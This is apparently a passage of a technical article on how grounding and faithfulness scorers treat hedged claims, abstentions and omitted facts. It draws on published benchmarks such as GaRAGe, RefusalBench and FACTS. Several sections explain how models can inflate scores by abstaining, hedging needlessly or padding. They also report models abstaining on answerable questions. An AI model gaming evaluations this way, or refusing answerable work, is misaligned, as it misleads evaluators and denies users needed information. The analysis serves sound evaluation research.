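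The expressions in EMBER mostly leave the claim intact. "I'm not sure, but the first prime after 50 is 53" still gives 53 as the answer, so marking it wrong is a mistake. "It may be 53" commits to less, so a lower mark is easier to defend. The judges in EMBER were 2024 models or older, and they graded correctness against a reference rather than support from a source, so the percentages may not apply to a current judge with a grounding prompt. Still, a developer who replaces an entailment classifier with a general-purpose judge could reverse the incentive, so that necessary hedges lower the score where needless ones used to raise it.

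### When the source is uncertain

Sometimes a summary should keep the source's hedge. If a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia", a summary that reports "pneumonia" is wrong, and the error could lead to treatment when the radiologist's wording called for another test. Language models often make this kind of mistake.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping the limits on whom it covers, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. Of every 100 summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, between 46 and 93 did, depending on the model and prompt.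 Subtracting the original 20 gives the paper's headline result, that these models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

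Many readers would accept "coffee does not increase" as a fair summary of "coffee did not increase", and Peters and Chin-Yee grant that such generalisations are not always a problem. They assessed only whether the summaries' conclusions went beyond the original, not whether they were true. Their examples also show why counting hedge words is a poor test. One trial found that patients given aspirin after hip or knee surgery had more blood clots within 90 days than patients given enoxaparin. Llama's summary began with the hedge "the study suggests" but still claimed more than the source by stating that enoxaparin "is more effective".

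Newer models have the same tendency. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4 nano, to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases of scientific findings, and in about 75% of cases when two of the models rewrote the findings as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, so a third or more of their changes made the statement more cautious.

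Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a similar pattern in longer clinical documents. They marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty in 1,200 documents and had three models summarise or simplify the text. Without suitable instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones.

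None of the three extraction policies correctly handles both overconfident and overly hedged answers. If the source has "possible pneumonia", an extractor that strips hedges causes both the faithful "possible pneumonia" and the overconfident "pneumonia" to fail. An extractor that drops hedged sentences gives no credit for the faithful version. One that keeps hedges scores both versions correctly, but if the source has a definite "pneumonia", it also passes "possible pneumonia", which is the error in answer D.

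### Counting only surplus hedging

A better test compares how strongly the response makes a claim with how strongly the source makes it. An evaluator finds the passage in the source that deals with the same matter, rates both statements on one scale, and subtracts:

surplus hedging = strength in the source − strength in the response

The categories that Du and colleagues use can be adapted into a scale: 3 for a definite statement, 2 for a probable one ("likely", "suggests"), 1 for a possible one ("may", "cannot exclude") and 0 for something the source does not assert. Subtracting the response's score from the source's gives a positive number if the response has added doubt and a negative number if it has overclaimed.

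| Source | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Ohio plant closed, costing $9 million (3) | "A plant closure may have played a part" (1) | +2, surplus hedge |
| "A second contract may lapse" (1) | "A second contract may lapse" (1) | 0, faithful |
| "A second contract may lapse" (1) | "A second contract will lapse" (3) | −2, overclaim |
| Nothing on the cause of the closure (0) | "A fire may have closed the plant" (1) | −1, unsupported |

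Under the last row, adding "may" to a claim no longer helps when the source doesn't address it, since even a possibility needs some basis in the text. For figures, the evaluator can instead compare how precise the answer and the source are. "Around $10 million" is a surplus hedge if the source gives $9 million, but "about $9 million" is faithful if the source has "roughly $9 million". When a conclusion has no matching sentence in the source, such as the inference that the closure accounts for three quarters of the lost revenue, the evaluator has to judge how firmly the source's facts support it. The report's figures ($9 million out of $12 million) establish this conclusion, so "possibly three quarters" would be a surplus hedge.

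The grading rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts a summary as faithful only if it keeps the strength of the original claim, and has a separate category for weakened claims. Other instruments focus more on overclaims. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), judges answer six questions about certainty, four of which check only whether the summary overstates the source. A model trained against those four could hedge every claim without penalty.

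Judging strength is hard even for people. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their automatic judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the group's average view somewhat better than a typical person did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders, without labelling the original, and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. They validated it only on pairs that express the same underlying claim, so an evaluator would have to match claims to source passages first. Du and colleagues also found that models distinguish poorly between neighbouring levels of uncertainty. It is therefore safer to ignore small gaps, such as "likely" against "probably", and to count a hedge as surplus only when the judge rates the source as clearly firmer in both orders,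 as it should for answer D.

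## How "the source does not say" is scored

Answer E, "The report does not say why", is an abstention, a response that declines to answer. An abstention is justified only if the source lacks the answer. Answer E is unjustified because the company report gives two reasons for the fall in revenue. If the user had asked who runs the company, which the report doesn't mention, "The report does not say" would have been the best available response. A scorer that treats these two cases alike will either reward unjustified abstentions or penalise justified ones.

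### Claims about a whole document

A checker can confirm most claims from a single passage. For example, it can accept "The Ohio plant closed" once it finds a sentence that says so. To confirm a claim of absence, such as "The report does not say why revenue fell", it must read the whole report, because one sentence giving a reason would make the claim false.

Scorers that split the source into pieces handle claims of absence badly. SummaC, for example, keeps the highest entailment probability from any single source sentence. The report's first sentence, "Revenue fell from $100 million to $88 million in Q3", gives no reason for the fall. A checker given only this sentence could reasonably accept answer E, and SummaC would keep that high score even though the next two sentences refute the answer. For these claims, a scorer should keep the lowest score across the passages, not the highest.

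A classifier might also reject answer E for the wrong reason. A sentence about revenue can't strictly entail a sentence about what a report leaves out, so a classifier trained on ordinary entailment pairs may label the relation neutral. It would then fail justified abstentions along with unjustified ones. "I don't know" is even harder to score, because it describes the answering model and no source could support it.

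Google Cloud advises developers to break a large source into smaller pieces before using its grounding service, which accepts up to 200 pieces of 10,000 characters each. The service counts a claim as grounded if at least one piece supports it, which suits claims that a source says something. Developers can also label each piece with its author or title, so that "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" passes if the label matches. The documentation has no similar example of a claim that Wikipedia leaves something out.

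Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, use a better rule for long sources. They split the text into 1,600-token chunks, ask a model whether each chunk is enough to answer the question, and treat the whole source as sufficient if any chunk is. An abstention is then justified only if every chunk lacks the answer. This rule misses answers that combine facts from different chunks, and it is more likely to produce a false positive as the number of chunks grows. If the model wrongly found an answer in 5% of chunks, independently of one another, the rule would misjudge 19% of unanswerable questions with four chunks (1 − 0.95⁴) and 64% with twenty, about the length of the longest FACTS Grounding documents.

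### Responses with no claims

Many scorers never check an abstention, because the extraction step finds no claim in it. Support precision is then zero divided by zero, so the developer has to choose what score to assign.

| Convention | Score with no claims | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | none | The response drops out of the average |
| Pass by default | 1 | An abstention ties with a perfect answer |
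| Fail by default | 0 | An abstention ties with an entirely invented answer |
| Add 1 to the number of claims | 0 | Short answers also lose: answer C gets 0.5 and answer A 0.83 |

The last convention, called smoothing, appears in some training rewards.

Ragas uses support precision, and its documentation doesn't cover answers with no statements. Older versions of the software logged the message "No statements were generated from the answer" and returned NaN ("not a number"). Data tools usually skip NaN values when averaging, which can raise a model's score. Suppose a model scores 0.98 on 60 easy questions and 0.70 on 40 hard ones, for an average of 0.87. If it abstains on all the hard questions, its average rises to 0.98.

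TruLens, another software library for testing language-model applications, has two conflicting rules. Its standard groundedness metric splits the response into sentences, removes trivial ones such as "Hi.", has a language model grade the rest against the source, and averages the grades on a scale from 0 to 1. The metric returns 0 if it has removed every sentence, but it also counts abstentions as grounded. A bare "I don't know" could therefore score 0 if the filter removes it and 1 if it doesn't. Because of the averaging, an abstention can also raise the score of a bad answer. One invented sentence followed by "The report gives no further details" would score 0.5 instead of 0.

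Google Cloud's service marks some sentences, such as "Here is what I found," as not needing a check. When a supported sentence about *Titanic* follows that one, the response scores 0.99, the same as a response with two supported sentences, so the exempt sentence does not seem to count toward the score. The documentation doesn't specify what a response made up only of exempt sentences scores, or whether "The report does not say" is exempt. A developer using the service to screen chatbot replies would have to test both.

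The choice of convention can change results greatly. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) tested how well models cite passages for their statements. They gave LLaMA-3 8B two worked examples and then 948 questions from a dataset called ASQA. It answered only 14 (1.48%), yet its citation score was 86.5 out of 100. On a second dataset, ELI5, it answered none of the 1,000 questions and scored 0. After training that included examples of when to abstain, it answered 535 of the ASQA questions (56%) and scored 88.3. The ASQA score barely changed between 14 answers and 535, which suggests that abstentions were left out of the average.

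### Telling justified from unjustified abstentions

There are four possible cases, depending on whether the source contains the answer and whether the model gives one.

| | Source contains the answer ("Why did revenue fall?") | Source lacks the answer ("Who is the chief executive?") |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers** | Right or wrong, and support precision can usually tell | Unsupported, even if the answer happens to be true |
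| **Model abstains** | Unjustified abstention | Justified abstention |

Support precision can't distinguish the two cases in the bottom row. If the model responds to both questions with "The report does not say", a scorer that receives only the source and the response has the same input each time, so it has to give both the same score. The standard TruLens metric and Google's service both use only the source and the response. A response that repeats the question, such as "The report does not say why revenue fell", contains enough information to distinguish the cases, but only if the scorer treats the sentence as a claim and searches the whole source.

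The direct solution is to give the scorer the question as well, as a second version of TruLens's metric does. When a response contains an abstention, the judge checks whether the source answers the question. If it does, the abstention gets a low score. Otherwise, it counts as grounded.

Judging sufficiency differs from checking entailment, which tests whether the source supports a particular answer. Joren and colleagues call a source sufficient if there is *some* plausible answer to the question, given the information in the source. A source that entails the given answer is sufficient, but a sufficient source may support a different answer. The source may also be wrong, which is acceptable here because grounding scorers don't check whether the source is correct.

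The standard for a sufficient source is strict. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the source adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Many users would be happy with "France" in both cases and would find an abstention pedantic.

To test whether a model can make this judgement, the researchers hand-labelled 115 difficult question-and-source pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93.0% of the labels. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way. An 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier, which also had the reference answers, matched 82.6%. It was right about 93.8% of the sources it marked as sufficient, but it found only 72.6% of the sufficient sources.

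The sufficiency judge needs no reference answer. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* promotes faithfulness metrics because they don't need one either, and so can run on live traffic. A developer could therefore add a sufficiency check to a live system without losing that advantage, though it would require another model call.

Sources that contain only part of an answer don't fit neatly into the table. Song, Sim and colleagues count a question as answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one of the claims in the reference answer. In ELI5, each reference answer has three claims, so a question is answerable if the documents support just one. They mark a model wrong if it abstains on such a question. The honest response would be to give the supported claim and say what is missing.

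### How often models abstain when they should

In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of abstention on 2,366 questions. They retrieved about 35,000 passages from the web and from private collections such as company emails and financial filings. Professional annotators labelled each passage's relevance and wrote long answers using only the relevant passages. For 427 questions, the annotators found too little information and wrote an abstention instead, such as "There is not enough grounding for an answer."

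The table gives results for five of the eleven models. The last column is calculated from the two rates and the number of questions in each group.

| Model | Abstained on the 427 unanswerable questions | Abstained on the 1,939 answerable questions | Share of its abstentions that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 2.3% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.2% | 2.3% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 1.4% | 20% |
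| Mixtral | 9.4% | 3.3% | 61% |
| Nova Lite | 7.5% | 1.4% | 46% |

GPT-4o did best, but it still tried to answer more than two thirds of the questions it should have declined. Mixtral abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and 3.3% of the answerable ones. Because there were four and a half times as many answerable questions, most of its abstentions were unjustified, and a scorer that accepted them all would have been wrong more often than right.

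On its own, the unadjusted factuality score that Sorodoc and colleagues report would probably not penalize an unjustified abstention, because it follows the FACTS rule of passing sentences that need no attribution. Their main scores add an eligibility check, which such an abstention should fail. They also report how often each kind of abstention occurs.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found the opposite fault in GPT-4o. To create unanswerable questions, they started with 100 questions from a single-passage dataset and 100 from GaRAGe, all of which strong models could answer. Language models then edited each question or its passages in one of 176 ways, for example by deleting a chief executive's name or adding a second revenue figure that conflicted with the first. Each type of flaw came in three strengths, and a competent model should still be able to answer at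 the lowest.

The researchers kept an edited case only if every checker model approved it. A human expert then reviewed 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the others. The final benchmarks have 1,600 and 1,506 cases.

On the single-passage set, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also abstained on more than 60% of the answerable ones, compared with 2.3% in GaRAGe. The test conditions probably explain much of this gap. The RefusalBench prompt gave the model a list of refusal codes, and the answerable cases contained small flaws meant to elicit them. A model's abstention rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one benchmark will hold in another system.

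Models with fewer false abstentions tended to have more missed abstentions (correlation −0.78). Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy on abstentions by less than one percentage point.

Muhamed and colleagues also required models to give the right reason for abstaining. Claude 4 Sonnet did best by that standard on the single-passage set, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best on the multi-document set, at 47.4%. These figures understate how often models notice a problem, because an abstention with the wrong reason counts as an error. But the reason matters to the reader. If a report gives revenue as $10 million in one place and $12 million in another, "The report does not say" is false and hides the conflict that "The report gives two figures" would reveal. Models used the vague reason "missing information" as a catch-all, choosing it for a quarter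 of all their responses on the single-passage set.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should abstain when it can answer a question but the source doesn't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the source was insufficient. Some answers came from training, while others came from filling a gap between two passages or guessing correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes and argue against always abstaining when the source is insufficient. Song, Sim and colleagues want every claim to come from the documents, so they count the same answers as failures. Grounding scorers are designed to do the same. The right approach depends on the task. A lawyer asking what a contract contains, for example, has no use for what the model learned about other contracts.

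Having any source at all also seems to make models more likely to answer. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, because retrieval is meant to help models answer, but the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient.

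Combining the two abstention rates into one number creates another problem, because a model that always abstains can outscore one that always answers when most questions are unanswerable. Song, Sim and colleagues propose Trust-Score, the average of a citation score, a score for correct answers and a score for abstaining at the right times. The abstention score is itself the average of two F-scores, one for finding the unanswerable questions and one for finding the answerable ones. On ELI5, 793 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable. A model that always abstains has a precision of 0.793 and a recall of 1 on the unanswerable questions, for an F-score of 0.885. Its other F-score is 0, so its abstention score is 44.2 out of 100, while a model that always answers gets 17.2. On ASQA, where most questions are answerable, a model that always abstains gets 26.3 and one that always answers gets 39.2.

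Neither model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, yet their ranking reverses when the mix of questions changes. The full Trust-Score limits the benefit of always abstaining, because the other two parts are then zero and the total on ELI5 is only 14.7. Still, the two separate rates show more about when a model abstains.

### How abstentions change a ranking

Leaving abstentions out of an average can change which model comes first. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes FACTS Search, a test in which models use a search engine to answer 1,884 difficult questions and a judge compares each response with a known correct answer. The "hedging rate" in the published table is the share of questions that a model does not attempt, so it measures abstentions rather than weakened claims. The table below gives the December 2025 results for five models, with the share of wrong answers calculated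 from the other figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 65.0% | 8.1% | 26.9% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 19.3% | 5.4% | 79.6% |

Of all 15 models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in accuracy on the questions it attempted but sixth in the share of all questions it got right. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked second on attempted questions and eleventh on all questions, while Grok 4 ranked tenth on attempted questions and third on all questions.

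The effect is larger when questions are harder for the models. In a companion test where models answered from memory, GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of questions and got only 16.0% right. It got 49.6% of the questions it attempted right, slightly more than GPT-5.1's 48.7%, even though GPT-5.1 got 43.2% of all questions right.

These tables don't show how many of the abstentions were justified. Every question has an answer that human raters confirmed, but a model that searched badly may not have found a passage containing it. In that case, the model was right to abstain given what it had found, and the error was in the search.

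### When abstaining pays

An evaluator can avoid hiding abstentions by giving them a payoff of their own. Suppose a right answer earns R points, a wrong answer W and an abstention A, and the model has a probability p of answering correctly. The expected payoff for answering is pR + (1 − p)W. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p > (A − W) ÷ (R − W)

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if p is above |
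|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstentions pass by default | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers cost 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answers cost 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under plain accuracy scoring, a model should always guess. If abstentions pass by default, answering never scores better than abstaining, and it ties only when the model is certain. A rule that gives abstentions half credit sets the same confidence threshold for answering as one that deducts 1 point for wrong answers, because the threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the payoffs for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

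Accuracy on attempted questions sets no fixed threshold for answering. If a model's current average is m, another answer raises the expected average only if its chance of being correct is greater than m. A model with an average of 0.9 gains by dropping every question on which its chance is below 0.9. That raises the average, which makes more questions worth dropping. Repeating this leaves only the question the model is most likely to get right.

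Which model does better on FACTS Search also depends on the payoffs. If each right answer scores one point, each wrong answer loses λ points and abstentions score zero, Gemini 3 Pro scores 83.8 − 11.8λ and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores 69.8 − 8.0λ. The two are equal when λ is about 3.7, so Gemini is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 3.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That threshold corresponds to a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 79% likely to be right.

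All these rules still pay the same for justified and unjustified abstentions. An evaluator who can judge answerability can separate them. For example, let right answers and justified abstentions earn 1, and let wrong answers and unjustified abstentions cost 1. Let q be the model's probability that the source contains the answer, and c its chance of getting the answer right if so, and assume that any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong. The expected payoffs are:

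answering: qc − (1 − qc) = 2qc − 1

abstaining: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when q > 1 ÷ (1 + c). With c at 0.9, the model should answer if it is at least 53% sure that the source contains the answer. With c at 0.5, the threshold is 67%. Under the simpler rule, where wrong answers lose 1 point and every abstention earns 0, a model with c at 0.5 never gains by answering, even when it knows that the answer is in the source. The four-part rule stops the model from avoiding hard questions by abstaining.

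Penalizing an unjustified abstention as heavily as a false answer goes too far. If the model is certain that the source contains the answer but can't work it out, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than an abstention. An unjustified abstention usually does less harm than a false answer, so its penalty should be smaller. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, a model that is certain the answer is there should guess only if c, its chance of being right, is above 0.25.

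A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how sure they were, more than 73% of responses came with the highest possible confidence, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A threshold can't separate correct responses from incorrect ones when both have the same confidence.

Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence in its answer with a judgement of whether the source was sufficient. To measure confidence in open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they asked for a probability along with the answer. They then trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the two signals, and used a threshold on that prediction to decide when the system should abstain. Compared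 with using confidence alone, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the HotpotQA dataset, when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for the smaller Gemma 27B on Musique, a harder dataset, probably because the model got so few questions right that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

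## Measuring coverage of the facts that matter

Unjustified abstentions and vague answers both leave out facts that the user needed. An evaluator who has a list of those facts can measure the omission directly:

coverage = needed facts that the response states correctly ÷ all needed facts

A response could reach full coverage by repeating the whole source, just as it can reach full support precision by saying very little. Evaluators therefore often combine the two measures into an F-score, their harmonic mean:

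F-score = 2 × support precision × coverage ÷ (support precision + coverage)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If an answer to the revenue question said only "The Ohio plant closed", its support precision would be 1 and its coverage 0.2, since it gives one of the five needed facts. The ordinary average of the two is 0.6, but the F-score, which is their harmonic mean, is 0.33.

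| Answer | Support precision | Coverage | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (all five facts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B ("six weeks") | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C ("challenges") | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D ("may have played a part") | 1 | 0 or 0.2 | 0 or 0.33 |
| E ("does not say why") | undefined, or 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer B now ranks well above C and D. E's F-score is 0 by convention, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

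The F-score can also favour stating a detail the model is unsure of. In the earlier example, the model is sure of four facts and 60% sure of the length of the closure, and support precision favoured writing "for a time". Under the F-score, an answer with "for a time" scores 0.89 because it covers only four of the five facts, while an answer that states the length scores 0.92 on average.

If each correct claim states one needed fact, an answer with S correct claims out of N has an F-score of 2S ÷ (N + M), where M is the number of needed facts. Another claim adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is correct, 2 to the numerator. It raises the expected score if its probability of being correct is greater than S ÷ (N + M). This break-even point is half the current F-score, so it is never above 50%.

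Padding still helps B a little, but it does not help C. If B added ten trivially true sentences, its support precision would rise to 0.93 and its F-score to 0.86. But its coverage would stay at 0.8, so no amount of padding could lift its F-score above 0.89.

### How specific a mention has to be

*LongRecall* (2025) defines a fact as covered when the response entails it, which reverses the test for support precision, where the source has to entail the claim. Weakening a statement in the response therefore can't raise coverage and often lowers it. For example, the company report entails the statement "The company faced challenges", but that statement does not entail that a plant closed.

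Answer D is harder to grade. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) has its judge count a fact as covered only if a careful reader who had nothing but the response would be confident that the fact is true. Being compatible with the fact isn't enough. By that standard D covers nothing, because its reader learns only that a closure may have mattered. A lenient grader who accepts any mention of the closure would give D one fact out of five. The two graders would also disagree about "The plant closed for more than a month" when the listed fact is "five weeks".

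The wording of the list matters just as much, because coverage only measures details that the list contains. If the list had "The closure lasted several weeks" instead of "five weeks", answer B would have full coverage. If its only entry were "The company had problems", answer C would too.

Sometimes several claims cover a fact only in combination. For example, "The plant closed on 3 July" and "It reopened on 7 August" together give the length of the closure. *LongRecall* points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims. A response with 20 claims has more than a million, so a program can't test them one by one. Jafari and colleagues show the judge all the claims at once and let it combine them.

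### A complete list of facts, from Formula 1

Most documents don't come with a list of the facts a good answer needs. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 races, where a program can derive that list from timing data. In an "undercut", for example, a driver changes tyres before a rival, hoping to gain time on the fresh ones. A good answer about this needs to include the lap on which each driver stopped, that it was an undercut, whether it worked and how much time it gained. The benchmark has 7,253 questions from 157 races between 2018 and 2026, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

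Santillana compared six models on a sample of 207 questions. Each model had to explain a decision using only the data it was given. A language model then extracted the claims, and a program checked them against the data.

| Model | Portuguese: support precision | Coverage | F-score | English: support precision | Coverage | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
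| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |

In Portuguese, ranking the models by F-score instead of support precision moved grok-4.3 from first to last and claude-sonnet-4-6 from last to first. Claude also rose from last to first in Spanish, but grok fell only from first to second. The order changed less in English, where Claude and grok swapped the top two places and DeepSeek rose from last to third.

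The result for grok is fragile, because its lead over gpt-5.5 in Portuguese support precision was 0.001 and the bottom five F-scores lie within 0.04 of one another. Claude's result is sturdier, because no other model covered much more than half of the facts in Portuguese. Claude made nearly 12 claims per answer in Portuguese, while the others made between 4 and 7.

All of these models gave a substantial share of the facts, and even grok's Portuguese answers gave 46%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that support precision misses large differences in coverage than that top-scoring models write empty answers. The English comparison is uneven because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked 71 of the 207 questions for grok and DeepSeek.

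On a separate task, summarising whole races, DeepSeek had the opposite fault. It covered 42% of the facts, but the data supported only 49% of its claims.

Santillana repeated the test with US weather forecasts, using 150 records per language and five of the models. Each record gives the temperature, wind, chance of rain or snow, and state of the sky. In English and Spanish, DeepSeek had the lowest support precision but the highest F-score. In English, its support precision was 0.86 and its coverage was 0.85, compared with 0.95 and 0.51 for Grok. In Portuguese, however, DeepSeek came last on support precision, coverage and F-score. Grok had the highest support precision in all three languages but never the highest F-score.

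#### Asking for every fact

The original prompt didn't ask for completeness, so the models that gave short answers may have been following instructions. To test this, Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Mean coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

| Model | Coverage, original prompt | Coverage, prompt asking for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
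| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Santillana concludes that the extra words didn't add the facts that mattered, and that the prompt didn't cause the low coverage. But Grok accounts for most of the fall in the mean. Without it, the mean drops only from 0.55 to 0.52.

It is odd that grok lost two thirds of its coverage when asked for more, especially as its support precision stayed at 0.88. A scoring failure could produce this pattern. Santillana describes one in the study's own runs, where rate limits made some claim extractions fail and the scorer recorded them as zeros. That lowered coverage and reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers. It is unclear whether something similar happened to grok. Asking for every fact helped only two of the five models in the experiment, so it is not a reliable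 remedy.

#### How far to trust the scores

Santillana is the paper's only author, and no human judges checked the scores. The automatic checks gave mixed results. Text built from true statements scored a perfect 1, and text with planted errors scored 0.59. Replacing the claim extractor with one from a different model family left the ranking of the systems unchanged. But scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of a separate language-model judge.

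The list is complete only for the types of fact the program is written to handle. In one answer, a model said that Verstappen was a driver's teammate and had caused a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data the model had received. The extractor had no category for such claims, so the answer got a perfect support score.

A fixed list is also easy to learn. Santillana trained several small models, one with only a billion parameters, on explanations generated from templates. All of them reached F-scores of about 0.98, well above the score of any large model. The templates state the listed facts, so these models may have learned the list without learning to explain a race, as Santillana acknowledges.

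### Essential facts written by people

People can write the list of facts when no program can derive it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes FACTS Multimodal, a set of about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, annotators listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. One question shows a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The two essential facts are the model and the year, and the museum where the train stands is non-essential.

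An automatic judge gives each response two verdicts. The first is on coverage, with the threshold set at half of the essential facts. The second is on contradiction, and a response fails if it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both. Of the five answers about revenue, only A would count as accurate, because B contradicts the report and the others cover too little.

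The table shows the five most accurate models. The last column is the no-contradiction rate minus accuracy, which gives the share of responses that contradicted nothing but left out too many essential facts.

| Model | No contradiction | Enough essential facts | Accurate (both) | No contradiction, too few facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% | 11.2% |
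| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 58.3% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% | 23.6% |

GPT-5 mini had the highest no-contradiction rate of all 15 models but came fifth on accuracy. The margins are small, and each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of about 3.5 points. The last column separates the models more clearly. More than a third of GPT-5 mini's contradiction-free responses lacked enough essential facts, compared with a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

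The judge probably inflates these shares. In a comparison of coverage verdicts, human raters passed about a third of the responses that the judge failed. The threshold of half lowers the shares, because a response can pass while leaving out a good deal.

Extra detail can also make a response fail. One model, asked to describe a mural of the alphabet, gave all four essential facts but wrote that the artist's signature was in white inside the mural. The signature is in black underneath, so the response failed, though a shorter description without that error would have passed.

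### When nobody can list the facts

Open-ended requests such as "Tell me about the history of Ohio" have no obvious list of needed facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls defining a complete one infeasible. Wei and colleagues, who built the SAFE scorer in 2024, proposed replacing the list with a target number of facts, K. If S is the number of supported claims in the response, then:

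coverage at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F-score at K = 2 × support precision × coverage at K ÷ (support precision + coverage at K)

VeriScore uses the F-score at K, which is 0 when an answer has no supported claims. Supported claims beyond the first K don't increase coverage, but unsupported claims still lower support precision.

The obvious difficulty is choosing K. The next table scores three of the answers about revenue with different targets.

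| Answer | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (all five facts) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B ("six weeks") | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| C ("challenges") | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The vague answer scores the same as the complete one and higher than B when K is 1. Raising K to 10 cuts the complete answer's score by a third, even though that answer includes everything the user needed.

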